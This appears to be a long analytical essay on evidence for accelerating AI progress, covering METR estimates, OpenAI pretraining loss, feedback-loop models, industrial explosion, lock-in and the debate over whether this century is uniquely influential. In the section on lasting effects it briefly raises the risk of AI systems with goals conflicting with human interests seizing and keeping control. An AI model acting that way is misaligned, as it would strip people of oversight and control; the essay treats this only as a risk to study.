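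After METR published its assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this by helping with research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If reasoning models had sped up the whole industry once and AI agents doing research had sped it up again, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as they were originally. Instead, each company's progress has doubled in speed only once. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI did.

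This is a serious alternative, and METR partly accepted it when it said other factors had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR's answer for the period since then is in the redacted evidence, but some support for it is public. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Scores for unreleased models make that harder to believe, and adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

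A new training method could raise the rate of improvement once, and the rate would then stay at the new level until the gains ran out. But if automated researchers are driving progress and the feedback is strong enough, the rate should keep rising as they improve. By nostalgebraist's reading, progress has been roughly steady since each company's jump, but Anthropic's data since October 2025 cover only about a year, which is too short to tell a steady rate from a slowly rising one.

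### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. The record covers 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The same test covers every model, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change.

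But progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. On this account, when the company solved its problems in about March 2026, it could use two years of human research at once, along with computing power that it had not yet put into pretraining. This would sharply reduce the loss without any help from automated researchers. It also fits how Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from that time, as two years of research coming to fruition.

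gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations have to do better. It is a reasonable demand, because a company that has fallen behind its own trend can improve very quickly while it catches up. The explanation would become less convincing if the loss kept falling at the new rate for another year or two, since OpenAI can use up its backlog only once.

The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but points out that the loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, when models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

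In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, but two indices of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this might be because models differ in how well they use a longer answer. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that AI capabilities accelerated sevenfold.

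### How close is self-sustaining acceleration?

If these measurements are roughly right, AI is already helping to improve AI. Some people would call that recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that improves itself without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this disagreement over the term by asking whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

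Even a large speed-up can fail this test. Suppose a new model doubles the amount of research that a company can do with its existing staff and chips, and the next model triples it. If ideas become 1.4 times as hard to find in the meantime, the pace rises from 2 to 3/1.4, or about 2.1 times the original, and the acceleration continues. If they become 1.6 times as hard to find, the pace falls to about 1.9, even though AI is helping more than before. METR's estimate of 1.9 covers a single period, so it is consistent with either case.

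Outside inputs were also growing throughout the period METR studied. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year in the formula he used. This growth helped sustain progress before AIs did research, and it makes their contribution look more self-sufficient than it is.

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback into separate effects, which researchers can estimate one at a time. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say the most uncertain effect is that of better AI on the speed of discovering new algorithms. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly separated the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

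Davidson thought the evidence for the first step had become much stronger. A moderate improvement in Anthropic's models seemed to have greatly increased the amount of useful research labour.

He changed his mind less about whether extra labour can raise research effort without extra chips. A twofold speed-up without a compute bottleneck counts against the view of economists who expected a bottleneck almost immediately. But he still thought a shortage of compute could slow progress later, especially if the best new algorithms work only in ever larger training runs. The evidence that labour can raise research effort without extra chips is also weaker than it looks, because Anthropic did not have a fixed stock of chips.

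Davidson thought the gains from reasoning models were a sign that research effort had been improving AI more than he had expected. If sceptics deny that AI labour caused the speed-up, they have to accept that ordinary research became more productive, which also makes an explosion more likely. But this argument depends on the higher productivity lasting. If reasoning models were a single lucky discovery, we can infer little from them about the next one.

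Davidson saw METR's report as strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

Nobody has a good estimate of how far current AI is from the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the separate effects, but Whitfill and Cunningham called those estimates a very loose first draft. They want AI companies to publish more of the relevant data, which their paper lists. The most useful evidence would be the pace of progress across several generations of models, adjusted for growth in staff and chips. If the adjusted pace kept rising, the acceleration would be sustaining itself.

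## Would much faster AI progress change the century for good?

A company could make ten years of AI progress in one year and leave the rest of the world much as it was. For the century to be decisive, better AI first has to transform technology and industry, and that transformation then has to last in its effects. The older argument needed only the second step, because it was based on growth in the whole economy, and a sharp rise in world output would already include output from farms, factories and power stations.

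### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 paper for Forethought sets out in detail how AI progress could spread to the rest of technology. It starts with the amount of research effort in the world. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold and the work done per unit of computing power grows about tenfold. As an example of this efficiency gain, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04.

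This growth makes little difference while AI can do only a small part of research. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match humans' total research effort across all fields within two decades. From then on, total research effort would grow at roughly AI's rate instead of the human rate. The table gives their two scenarios for the ten years after that.

| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
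|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |
| Human research effort | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |

Only the aggressive scenario includes a software feedback loop. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year, even though power shortages have stopped training runs from growing.

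Because of diminishing returns, making progress ten times as fast takes far more than ten times the effort. Using an equation like the one Jones introduced, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort has to grow at least 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade, and that ten-million-fold growth would produce more than 300 years' worth.

The required growth depends heavily on λ, which measures how much extra researchers help when many work at once. Suppose research effort normally grows by 4% a year, and technology advances at the steady pace this allows. In Jones's equation, the growth needed to fit the next century of progress into ten years is then:

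| λ | Growth in research effort needed over the decade |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 850-fold |
| 0.5 | about 25,000-fold |
| 0.3 | about 2.8 million-fold |

This calculation doesn't depend on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, because the same discoveries are equally hard whether they take a decade or a century. All three figures are below the ten-million-fold growth in the conservative scenario, so the conclusion holds even if researchers get in one another's way a great deal.

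The conclusion also doesn't depend on a software loop. If AI software stopped improving, a thousandfold increase in computing power would still exceed the 600-fold requirement. This matters because the 10,000-fold gain in algorithms is less certain, since training runs stop growing in the conservative scenario and Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains of the past decade depended on scale.

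A bigger problem is that research requires more than thinking. Drug trials take years, and particle physicists need accelerators. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising their requirement about tenfold, to 10,000-fold, but extra thinking doesn't remove a bottleneck in experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, with the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, no amount of extra thinking in the same laboratories can more than double research effort.

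They expect laboratories to limit progress much less than this. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiments, reanalyse old data and use simulations in some fields. Society would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and eventually robots to work in them. They add that progress is an average over fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine stood still.

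That last point makes the claim of "a century of progress" easier to defend but less important. A century's worth of theorems would do much less to decide the future than a century's worth of weapons, medicines and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not, and their view is reasonable if AI can also speed up the building of laboratories and machines.

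### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill distinguished three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software for existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, which involves building factories, machines and power supplies.

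The software loop could run fastest, but the other two could keep AI progress accelerating after software alone had run out of easy improvements.

Feedback loops that include chip production would change the world outside AI companies more than a loop in which AI improves only its software. The software loop could run for some time inside a few data centres. By the time robots are rapidly building chip factories, AI must already be good at construction, manufacturing and probably mining, so much of industry will have changed.

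MacAskill and Moorhouse call the wider version of this an "industrial explosion". If robots could do nearly all physical work, they could build more robots, along with the mines and power plants to supply them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how quickly people can build factories and robots today. Living things can copy themselves in days or weeks, which suggests to them that even faster growth is physically possible.

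Earth has room for a lot of this growth. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide 100 times as much.

The start would be slower, because people have to help build the first good robots. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They hope robots will get cheaper as solar panels did. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so each doubling of capacity cut the price by about 27%. But those doublings took almost fifty years. The comparison supports the claim that robots will become cheap if people build enough of them, but it doesn't show how long that will take.

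### How the loops could reinforce one another

Two feedback loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate when combined. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an economic model of research in several sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better software can lead to better chips and better chips to better software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning super-exponential, if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

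In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Humans still do almost all the research in those other sectors, so it seems odd that automating 5% of it could matter.

A simplified calculation with two earlier estimates of r shows how it could. Suppose r for software is 0.83, the figure from the chess program Stockfish. On fixed chips, a 1% increase in AI research labour eventually makes software 0.83% better, which adds 0.83% to the labour. That leads to a smaller improvement, and the loop fizzles. Now let AI also do 5% of the research on chips, so that 1% more AI labour raises total chip research by 0.05%. With an r of 5 for chips, as in Bloom and colleagues' data, the chips become 0.25% better and can run 0.25% more AI researchers. The original 1% now produces:

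0.83% + (0.05 × 5)% = 1.08%

Each round is therefore slightly larger than the last. If higher output also paid for more chips, the total would be higher still.

The example also shows that the result can depend heavily on r. An r of 5 is probably too high for a loop that adds mainly labour, and with an r of 3 the total would be 0.98%, too low for growth to accelerate. Even a total above 1% would not show how soon growth would accelerate, because each round includes a new generation of chips, which may take years to design and make.

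The six years also start from the full automation of software research, which Davidson and colleagues assume rather than predict. They set the simulation's inputs to match recent AI trends, which may overstate the returns to software research. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but economists disagree about how fast that will be.

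The economists Jones and Tonetti also model an economy in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas, and they find that growth accelerates. But they base the pace of automation on its history, and output in their model is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. Their economy has "weak links", tasks that people still do slowly and that hold back everything else. If AI takes over tasks no faster than earlier machines did, a forecast like theirs is much more plausible than a singularity in six years. Past automation is a poor guide, though, if one technology can learn most of the remaining tasks at once.

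The 2026 model brings economic growth theory back into an argument that had largely moved away from the world economy. Its economic loop resembles the one between resources and ideas that Karnofsky described in 2021. But the model uses recent AI data instead of estimates of ancient output, so it doesn't depend on whether Kremer and Roodman were right about the distant past.

### The case that research matters less

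Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect AI to cause very fast growth, but mainly by doing ordinary work. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, they argue that research has contributed less to growth than people assume. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that private and public research together supplied about 0.4 percentage points of this, or about a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

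They also compare the effects of adding labour and adding research. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, probably five times as much as a 1% increase in research does. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI companies should therefore earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research. The resulting larger economy could buy more machines and learn from using them, and might grow at least ten times as fast as today's.

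These figures show what research contributed when the number of researchers grew slowly. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten million-fold. On Erdil and Barnett's numbers, a 1% increase in research raises output by about 0.12%, so that growth would raise output about sevenfold. The economy would need 25 times as much ordinary labour to achieve the same increase. An estimate based on small changes is unreliable for such a large one, but the calculation shows that research could be the main source of future growth even if it contributed only a fifth of past growth.

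Economic value is also a poor measure of how decisive a technology is. The atomic bomb added almost nothing to output per worker, yet it increased the harm a war could do to humanity. A cheap engineered virus or a reliable surveillance system could affect the next thousand years more than automating all office work.

Erdil and Barnett have a stronger argument about the order in which AI will take over jobs. They looked at a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and applying for grants. They judged that abstract reasoning was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. AI that could do all of a medical scientist's work could probably already do most other jobs. They therefore expect AI to replace workers in many industries before it takes over science, causing several waves of disruption that everyone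 would notice.

This is convincing for medicine, but AI research involves very little handling of tissue. Claude already does some of it at Anthropic with only high-level supervision. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts the opposite order from Erdil and Barnett's. AI companies have strong reasons to put their best people on improving the abilities that speed up AI research, so for a year or two public models might be much worse at other work than they could be. Automation would then come more abruptly for a teacher or a novelist than for an AI researcher.

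Both sides could be right about the jobs they know best. AI may take over AI research early and medical research late. The gap between the two would then depend on how quickly much better AI software learns to deal with laboratories, customers and machinery.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about this too. In their November 2026 discussion with Patel, Kokotajlo said that many of AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerated. Erdil doubted that progress would accelerate that much. He still expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

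Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is a large change from his earlier view. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier estimate for AI that drives substantial growth as 30 to 35 years or more, compared with Barnett's 10 to 15. So Erdil, recently one of the most cautious forecasters in this debate, now expects full automation well before 2100, even without a software explosion.

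Adoption would add some delay, since companies and governments take time to change how they work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that nothing AI companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. But even a twenty-year delay would leave the transformation inside this century, so slow adoption is a much better objection to *AI 2027* than to Karnofsky's claim.

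### What would have to last

Human extinction is the simplest way for this century to have permanent effects, because it would last without stable institutions to maintain it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an explosion in technology to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. Engineered diseases could spread faster and kill a larger share of the people they infect than natural ones, and a larger industrial base could produce far more nuclear weapons. AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests might also take control and keep it.

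If people survive and stay in charge, their choices have lasting effects only when something stops later generations from undoing them. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a ruler with an automated army and bureaucracy might need almost nobody's consent. A company that led the industrial explosion could perhaps build such an army from scratch.

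Taking power is easier than keeping it for a thousand years, because rulers die and their successors want different things. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries, partly because people can copy the texts exactly. A regime could copy AI systems just as exactly, and unlike a text, the copies could enforce its values. Countries could also have AI systems enforce a treaty even after both sides came to regret it. A world government would have no outside rivals to force it to change.

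Karnofsky reasoned in a similar way in 2021. Societies change partly because people age and die, populations shift, and natural events cause disruption, and he thought technology could greatly weaken all these causes. Digital people, for example, would not have to age. Competition would be harder to remove, since societies that want to stay the same may still have to adapt to rivals. A permanent outcome therefore seems to require one group to win or the rivals to find a way to stop competing.

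Karnofsky called this one of the weakest points of his series, and no detailed technical report supported it. He could cite only informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy.

The standard is very demanding if "permanent" means billions of years. A regime with the same chance of collapse every year needs a yearly risk below about 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a million years, the risk must be below about one in 1.4 million, and for a billion years, below about one in 1.4 billion. No human institution has lasted long enough for us to know whether such low risks are possible. A regime might become more stable after defeating its rivals and spreading to other planets, but that is a guess about societies unlike any that have existed.

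Growth history gives no reason to expect this kind of stability. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because industrial growth brought down monarchies and empires that had lasted for centuries. Automated AI research gives no reason to expect stability either, because the growth equation is the same whether the AI systems obey one ruler, work for thousands of competing companies or obey nobody. Faster research could also improve both surveillance and ways to evade it.

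The relevant evidence would be about other questions, such as whether AI systems can pass on fixed values to their successors without error, and whether a small group with better technology could hold off everyone else. Finding that r is 2 instead of 1.2 would not answer either question.

### Does speed make mistakes harder to undo?

To show how speed affects decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

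If people thought and acted ten times as fast while technology advanced ten times as fast, the same history would take less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but elections, court cases and negotiations would still take time.

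Hurried decisions are more likely to be bad, but most bad decisions can be reversed. Speed makes them harder to reverse mainly when it lets someone gain a lead that others can't close. In ordinary exponential growth, a country one year ahead of an equally fast-growing rival keeps the same proportional advantage forever. In hyperbolic growth, the advantage increases. In the earlier example, where size is 200/(200 − t), a country one year ahead of its rival on the same curve is 0.5% larger at the start, 11% larger after 190 years and twice as large after 198.

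That calculation assumes the follower can't copy the leader, but software is much easier to copy than a factory. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He worries that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and that the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own systems going wrong. Theft would reduce the risk that one company dominates the world, but it would make a dangerous race harder to stop.

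The kind of acceleration matters as well as its speed. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes a software explosion as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories. Governments can see a factory being built, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through several countries, so more people would have a chance to object. A software explosion could be far along before anyone outside the company knew.

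Lock-in doesn't require fast progress, however. A loyal automated army that took eighty years to develop would be just as loyal as one that took eight. Fast progress doesn't guarantee lock-in either, because in a world that changes ten times as fast, a new regime's advantages may become obsolete ten times as fast. Faster progress makes lasting effects more likely if the technologies that preserve power arrive before people have agreed on how to control them.

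A slower transformation might even make the century more decisive in Karnofsky's sense, which requires that people can direct their influence. If Erdil and Barnett are right that AI will disrupt most jobs before it transforms science, voters and governments will have years of warning. They could use that time to prevent anyone from seizing permanent control, or to write an unchangeable constitution for a world government.

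## Is the claim too extraordinary to believe without growth history?

Humanity may have millions of centuries ahead of it, and only one can be the most important. Some people therefore doubt the decisive-century claim before they look at any evidence about AI. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky called this kind of doubt probably the biggest reason he had been sceptical for many years. Growth history gave him part of an answer, because the curve was heading for an explosion in the middle of this century, which made the century stand out without any theory of AI. Writers who no longer use the curve need another reason to think the present is so unusual.

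### A one-in-a-million claim

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019) made the objection precise. MacAskill called one time more influential than another if someone trying to improve the long-term future could do more good with extra resources at that time. Influence in this sense depends on what people know as well as on what is happening. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of finding out, would not have been very influential.

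MacAskill supposed, very roughly, that civilization has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, until the last stars form. That chance alone makes the expected future a million centuries long. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the starting probability that it is this one is one in a million.

That is odds of 1 to 999,999. Evidence multiplies the odds by its Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To reach even odds, we would need evidence about a million times likelier in the most influential century than in any other. MacAskill pointed out that a medical trial just reaching the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". It would take thirteen independent, positive trials with a factor of 3 for the combined factor to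 pass a million.

He also thought the claim was "fishy", which is worse than unlikely. Any order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but a random-looking order gives us no reason to doubt what we see. If the cards come out in perfect order, we should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect their own reasoning. They notice current events more easily than past or future ones, and those who want the world to take a risk seriously have a motive to exaggerate it. People have also overestimated the dangers of new technologies, including trains and bicycles.

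MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, describes how the philosopher Li Si, in ancient China, urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si had a point, since China had emperors for the next two thousand years. But many people have had equally good reasons to think their own time was special, including early Christians and those who lived through the world wars.

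MacAskill guessed that at least one century in a hundred would seem decisive to the people in it. If so, the evidence that our century seems decisive has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior probability of one in a million only to one in 10,000. After taking into account some general reasons to think the present is unusual, he put the probability that our century is decisive at 0.1% to 1%, though he said these numbers felt very made-up.

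### Other starting probabilities

In a comment under the post, Toby Ord objected to giving every century the same chance. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so the probability should fall as we look further ahead.

Ord started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that if something hasn't happened in n periods, and we know nothing else about how likely it is, the chance that it happens in the next period is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so by this rule the chance of a first pivotal event this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count people instead of centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. A variant of the rule that he slightly preferred halves both chances.

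The table compares these starting points. Its last column shows the probability after evidence with a Bayes factor of 100.

| Starting assumption | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed for even odds | Probability after a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each of a million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Equal chance for the first tenth of them only | 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
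| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | about 2,000 | 5% |
| Laplace's rule, counting people | 1 in 20 | 19 | 84% |

Given the same evidence, the claim is almost certainly false in the first row and probably true in the last. Ord therefore said that MacAskill's argument depends mostly on the starting probability.

MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives strange answers to similar questions. By that rule, the first person who ever lived should have been 50% sure of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. The rule's answer also depends on when we start counting. Counting from the beginning of farming, about 120 centuries ago, gives a chance of 1 in 122, while counting from the Industrial Revolution gives a chance better than 1 in 5.

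Ord answered that he would not apply the rule to strength when we know how many people will follow, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He also thought MacAskill's method proved too much, because it implies that extinction or permanent lock-in within the next hundred years is almost impossible, even after considering the evidence for them.

Ord seems right that earlier centuries should get more weight, and MacAskill agreed, though he thought Ord's rule went too far. The figure of 1 in 20 is much less secure. It is the chance of a pivotal event, and MacAskill noted that people might live through one without being able to influence it. Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill's approach would have made it look incredibly unlikely that life would reach the Moon in humanity's first million years, while Ord's would have made it surprising that this took so long.

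The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a different problem in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). MacAskill's calculation assumes an enormous future, but many people think the present is decisive because humanity might not survive it. Mogensen pointed out that if we don't know how long the future will be, we have to average the probability over the possible lengths instead of dividing one by the average length.

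Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that it is the first of a million. The average length is about 900,000 centuries, which suggests a starting probability of 1 in 900,000. The correct calculation is:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.1

The probability is therefore about 10%, or 90,000 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the case where this is the last century, and so the most influential one left.

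In a 2020 correction to his post, MacAskill said he meant to consider only enormous futures, and in those the chance is still one in a million. But if people alive now can prevent extinction, their actions determine whether the enormous future happens. Mogensen's correction therefore supports those who expect this century to be decisive because of extinction. It gives much less support to Karnofsky's claim about values that last for billions of years, which requires a long future.

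MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on the starting probability. People have become more influential as their knowledge has improved. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and knew nothing about how long humanity might last. Our descendants will know more than we do, so we should expect them to be more influential still. Mogensen replied that this makes the present the most influential time so far, which should be very unlikely by MacAskill's own method. The trend would also end if something permanent happened first, so it doesn't rule out an early lock-in.

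### Why every view is strange

Karnofsky answered that any view of humanity's future implies something just as strange. Even if people took 100,000 years to settle the galaxy, we would still be among the first of a vast number of people, and that delay would be less than one pixel wide on a chart of the galaxy's history. The alternative is that our descendants never settle the galaxy. Karnofsky thought this more likely than not, but thought it would be strange to be nearly certain of it.

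MacAskill's own figures support the point about being early. His paper considers a future with a trillion trillion people, and about 100 billion have lived so far. A person picked at random from all of them would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion. Anyone who expects that future already accepts a coincidence far less likely than one in a million, and ordinary evidence about the date is enough to establish it. Being early makes being influential less surprising, though the two are not the same.

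This argument relies on the galaxy looking empty and space travel seeming possible, not on growth data. Karnofsky said that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind a great deal. But the argument picks out a period of perhaps 1,000 centuries, and he conceded that the slower version is less urgent for people alive today.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a later post about the burden of proof, Karnofsky tried to narrow the period. He thought a 10% chance that a stable galaxy-wide civilization will begin within the next 100 centuries was reasonable, which is 1 in 1,000 for each century. His own probability that this century is the most important, in one sense or another, was 15–30%. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15–30% requires further evidence with a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430.

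He offered several reasons to think this century special, which use very different evidence:

| Reason | Evidence it uses | Period it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| The galaxy looks empty and people might settle it | Astronomy and guesses about technology | About 1,000 centuries |
| Growth at today's rate can't last | The modern growth rate | About 80 centuries |
| The economy has grown more in two centuries than in all earlier history | Modern output and a rough figure for earlier output | The last few centuries |
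| People have tried to build AI only since about 1956 | The history of AI research | The coming decades |
| Growth sped up for thousands of years and could do so again | Growth history | This century |

Only the last reason depends on a reliable record of ancient growth rates. The third also uses an old figure, but it would still hold if that figure were wrong by a factor of two.

MacAskill also thought today's fast growth was the strongest argument that the present is influential. If critical technologies decide the future, people are most likely to discover them while technology is advancing quickly. He reasoned that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should also see at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000-year period we live in. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that 10% gives this century 0.1%, a thousand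 times his original starting probability.

Unlike modern growth, growth history could show which of those 100 centuries matters most. If Roodman's curve were right, growth would peak in this century, and most of the 10% probability would fall on it. Someone who trusted the curve completely could therefore raise this century's probability by up to a factor of 100, but the early data are so poor that the curve justified a much smaller increase.

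### What can replace the curve?

The short history of AI can also make the claim somewhat less extraordinary. Karnofsky cited an Open Philanthropy report that estimated when human-level AI would arrive using as little information about AI as possible. It extended Laplace's approach to the years, researchers and computing power already put into the field. Because most of that effort is recent, the next few decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made. The report's best guess was an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

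Multiplying that 20% by Karnofsky's odds for what would follow gives a chance of about 10% that this century brings the transformation and 5% that the result is permanent. His full estimates were about one in three and one in six, so a calculation that uses neither growth history nor any details of AI progress comes within a factor of about three of them. But it still relies on his judgment for the later steps, including lock-in.

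Karnofsky also used growth history to answer a second objection, that the world doesn't change that fast. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and he thought PASTA might raise this to 100% or more. He admitted that steady growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. His main reply was that growth had accelerated over the longer run of history.

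Automated AI research is a weaker reply to this objection than growth history. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is evidence of a change inside one company, and the world economy has not sped up similarly. Without the long pattern of accelerating growth, the best precedent is a single jump, the Industrial Revolution.

### A long pattern and a causal model

In 2019 MacAskill complained that the arguments for a decisive time were informal. He said that they generally used no data or trends and didn't describe well-understood mechanisms, and that few outsiders had examined them. Much of this has changed. Thorstad, Erdil and others have criticized the argument in detail, and researchers have estimated the returns to AI research and measured its pace. This evidence helped change MacAskill's mind. So did the recent success of predictions based on mechanisms,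 which partly answers his earlier worry that such reasoning is too unreliable.

A causal model can sometimes justify believing a claim that started with a tiny probability. MacAskill put the yearly risk of a major asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million. But if astronomers tracked a large asteroid heading for Earth, we would believe them after a few weeks of measurements, because the laws of motion are well tested and anyone with a good telescope could check the result.

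The model of automated AI research is much less reliable. Nobody has tested its growth equation at the speeds of an intelligence explosion, and estimates of r vary widely. Better measurements could narrow that range, but they would not reveal factors the equation leaves out, such as Trammell's limit on parallel research.

Errors of this kind limit how much evidence a forecast can provide. If one in ten models like this would predict an explosion even in a century when none was coming, the prediction has a Bayes factor of at most 10, however carefully anyone measures the inputs. A factor of 10 would raise a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1%, or one of 1 in 20 to about 34%.

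Growth history is valuable alongside the AI evidence because its errors have different causes. Roodman's curve does not rely on data about computing, and a bad estimate of the population in the year 1 has no effect on METR's measurements. When two pieces of evidence are independent, their Bayes factors multiply. If the AI evidence had a factor of 10, adding growth history with a factor of only 5 would raise the combined factor to 50. Dropping growth history therefore weakens the case even for someone who finds the AI model more convincing.

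But the two were never fully independent, because Kremer's theory and the software models both assume that more researchers produce faster progress. If that assumption is wrong, both are weakened. Anyone relying on a pattern without a theory also gets no warning when its cause stops operating. With a causal model, critics can at least see which step to dispute.

### Evidence from interested parties

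The people who made the case from growth history were not neutral. Karnofsky disclosed that three of the four sets of evidence in his post came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped run. But much of the underlying data came from historians and economists with no stake in AI. Garfinkel could examine the same population figures and reach a different conclusion.

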